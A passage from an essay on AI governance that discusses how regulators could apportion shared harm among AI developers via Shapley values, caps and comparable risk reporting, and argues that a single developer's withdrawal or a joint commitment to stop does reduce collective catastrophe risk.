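Under a shared budget, a regulator can make room for the safer tool by requiring the earlier firms to improve theirs. The regulator must then assign each tool a share of the harm, and the shares must add up to the total. If it assigned firms A and B their increments of 10 each, it would count 20 frauds against the budget when the tools had added 40. Shapley values would add up to 40. The budget also needs an authority that can refuse a release or make a firm reduce the harm from an older tool, which is difficult if the older tool is an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

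Reporting both figures is the easiest remedy to start with, because a company can do it without waiting for its rivals or for a new law. Reporting does not stop any release, but a regulator would need both figures to run a cap or a budget. The figures have to be comparable across companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) found that companies' different and sometimes incompatible methods make it hard to see the overall risk and what each developer contributes to it. It favors risk tiers, which are categories of expected harm for which companies specify responses in advance. If every company used the same tiers, a regulator could compare their reports, but it would still need a separate estimate for all the systems together.

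### What one developer can control

A developer can object that it should not have to keep a total under a cap when it controls only its own part. If the cap were 240 frauds, firm A could withdraw its tool and the country would still have 250. A strict cap might also stop a careful firm because of what careless firms had done. The objection is sound, though limited, and is a good reason for a government rather than a single company to enforce the cap.

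It does not follow that the firm may ignore the total. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, describes an "inefficacy argument" that the effects of an act give nobody a reason to refrain from it if the act makes no difference to a collective harm. But firm A's withdrawal would prevent 10 frauds, so the premise that one act makes no difference is false here. The premise is also doubtful for frontier AI, because there are only about three to ten leading developers, depending on the count. If their risks overlap little and are about equal, each contributes between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total is a 10% chance of catastrophe, each developer adds at least one percentage point, which few people would accept from any other industry.

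If the risks overlap heavily, one developer's withdrawal does much less, but an agreement to withdraw together can do far more. In the three-developer example, one withdrawal lowers the risk by 2.88 points, while three together remove all 89.28. A developer that can't safely stop alone could promise to stop if the other two do. If they refused, it would lose nothing by having promised, but the risk wouldn't fall. If they agreed, each developer would still need a way to check that the others had stopped.
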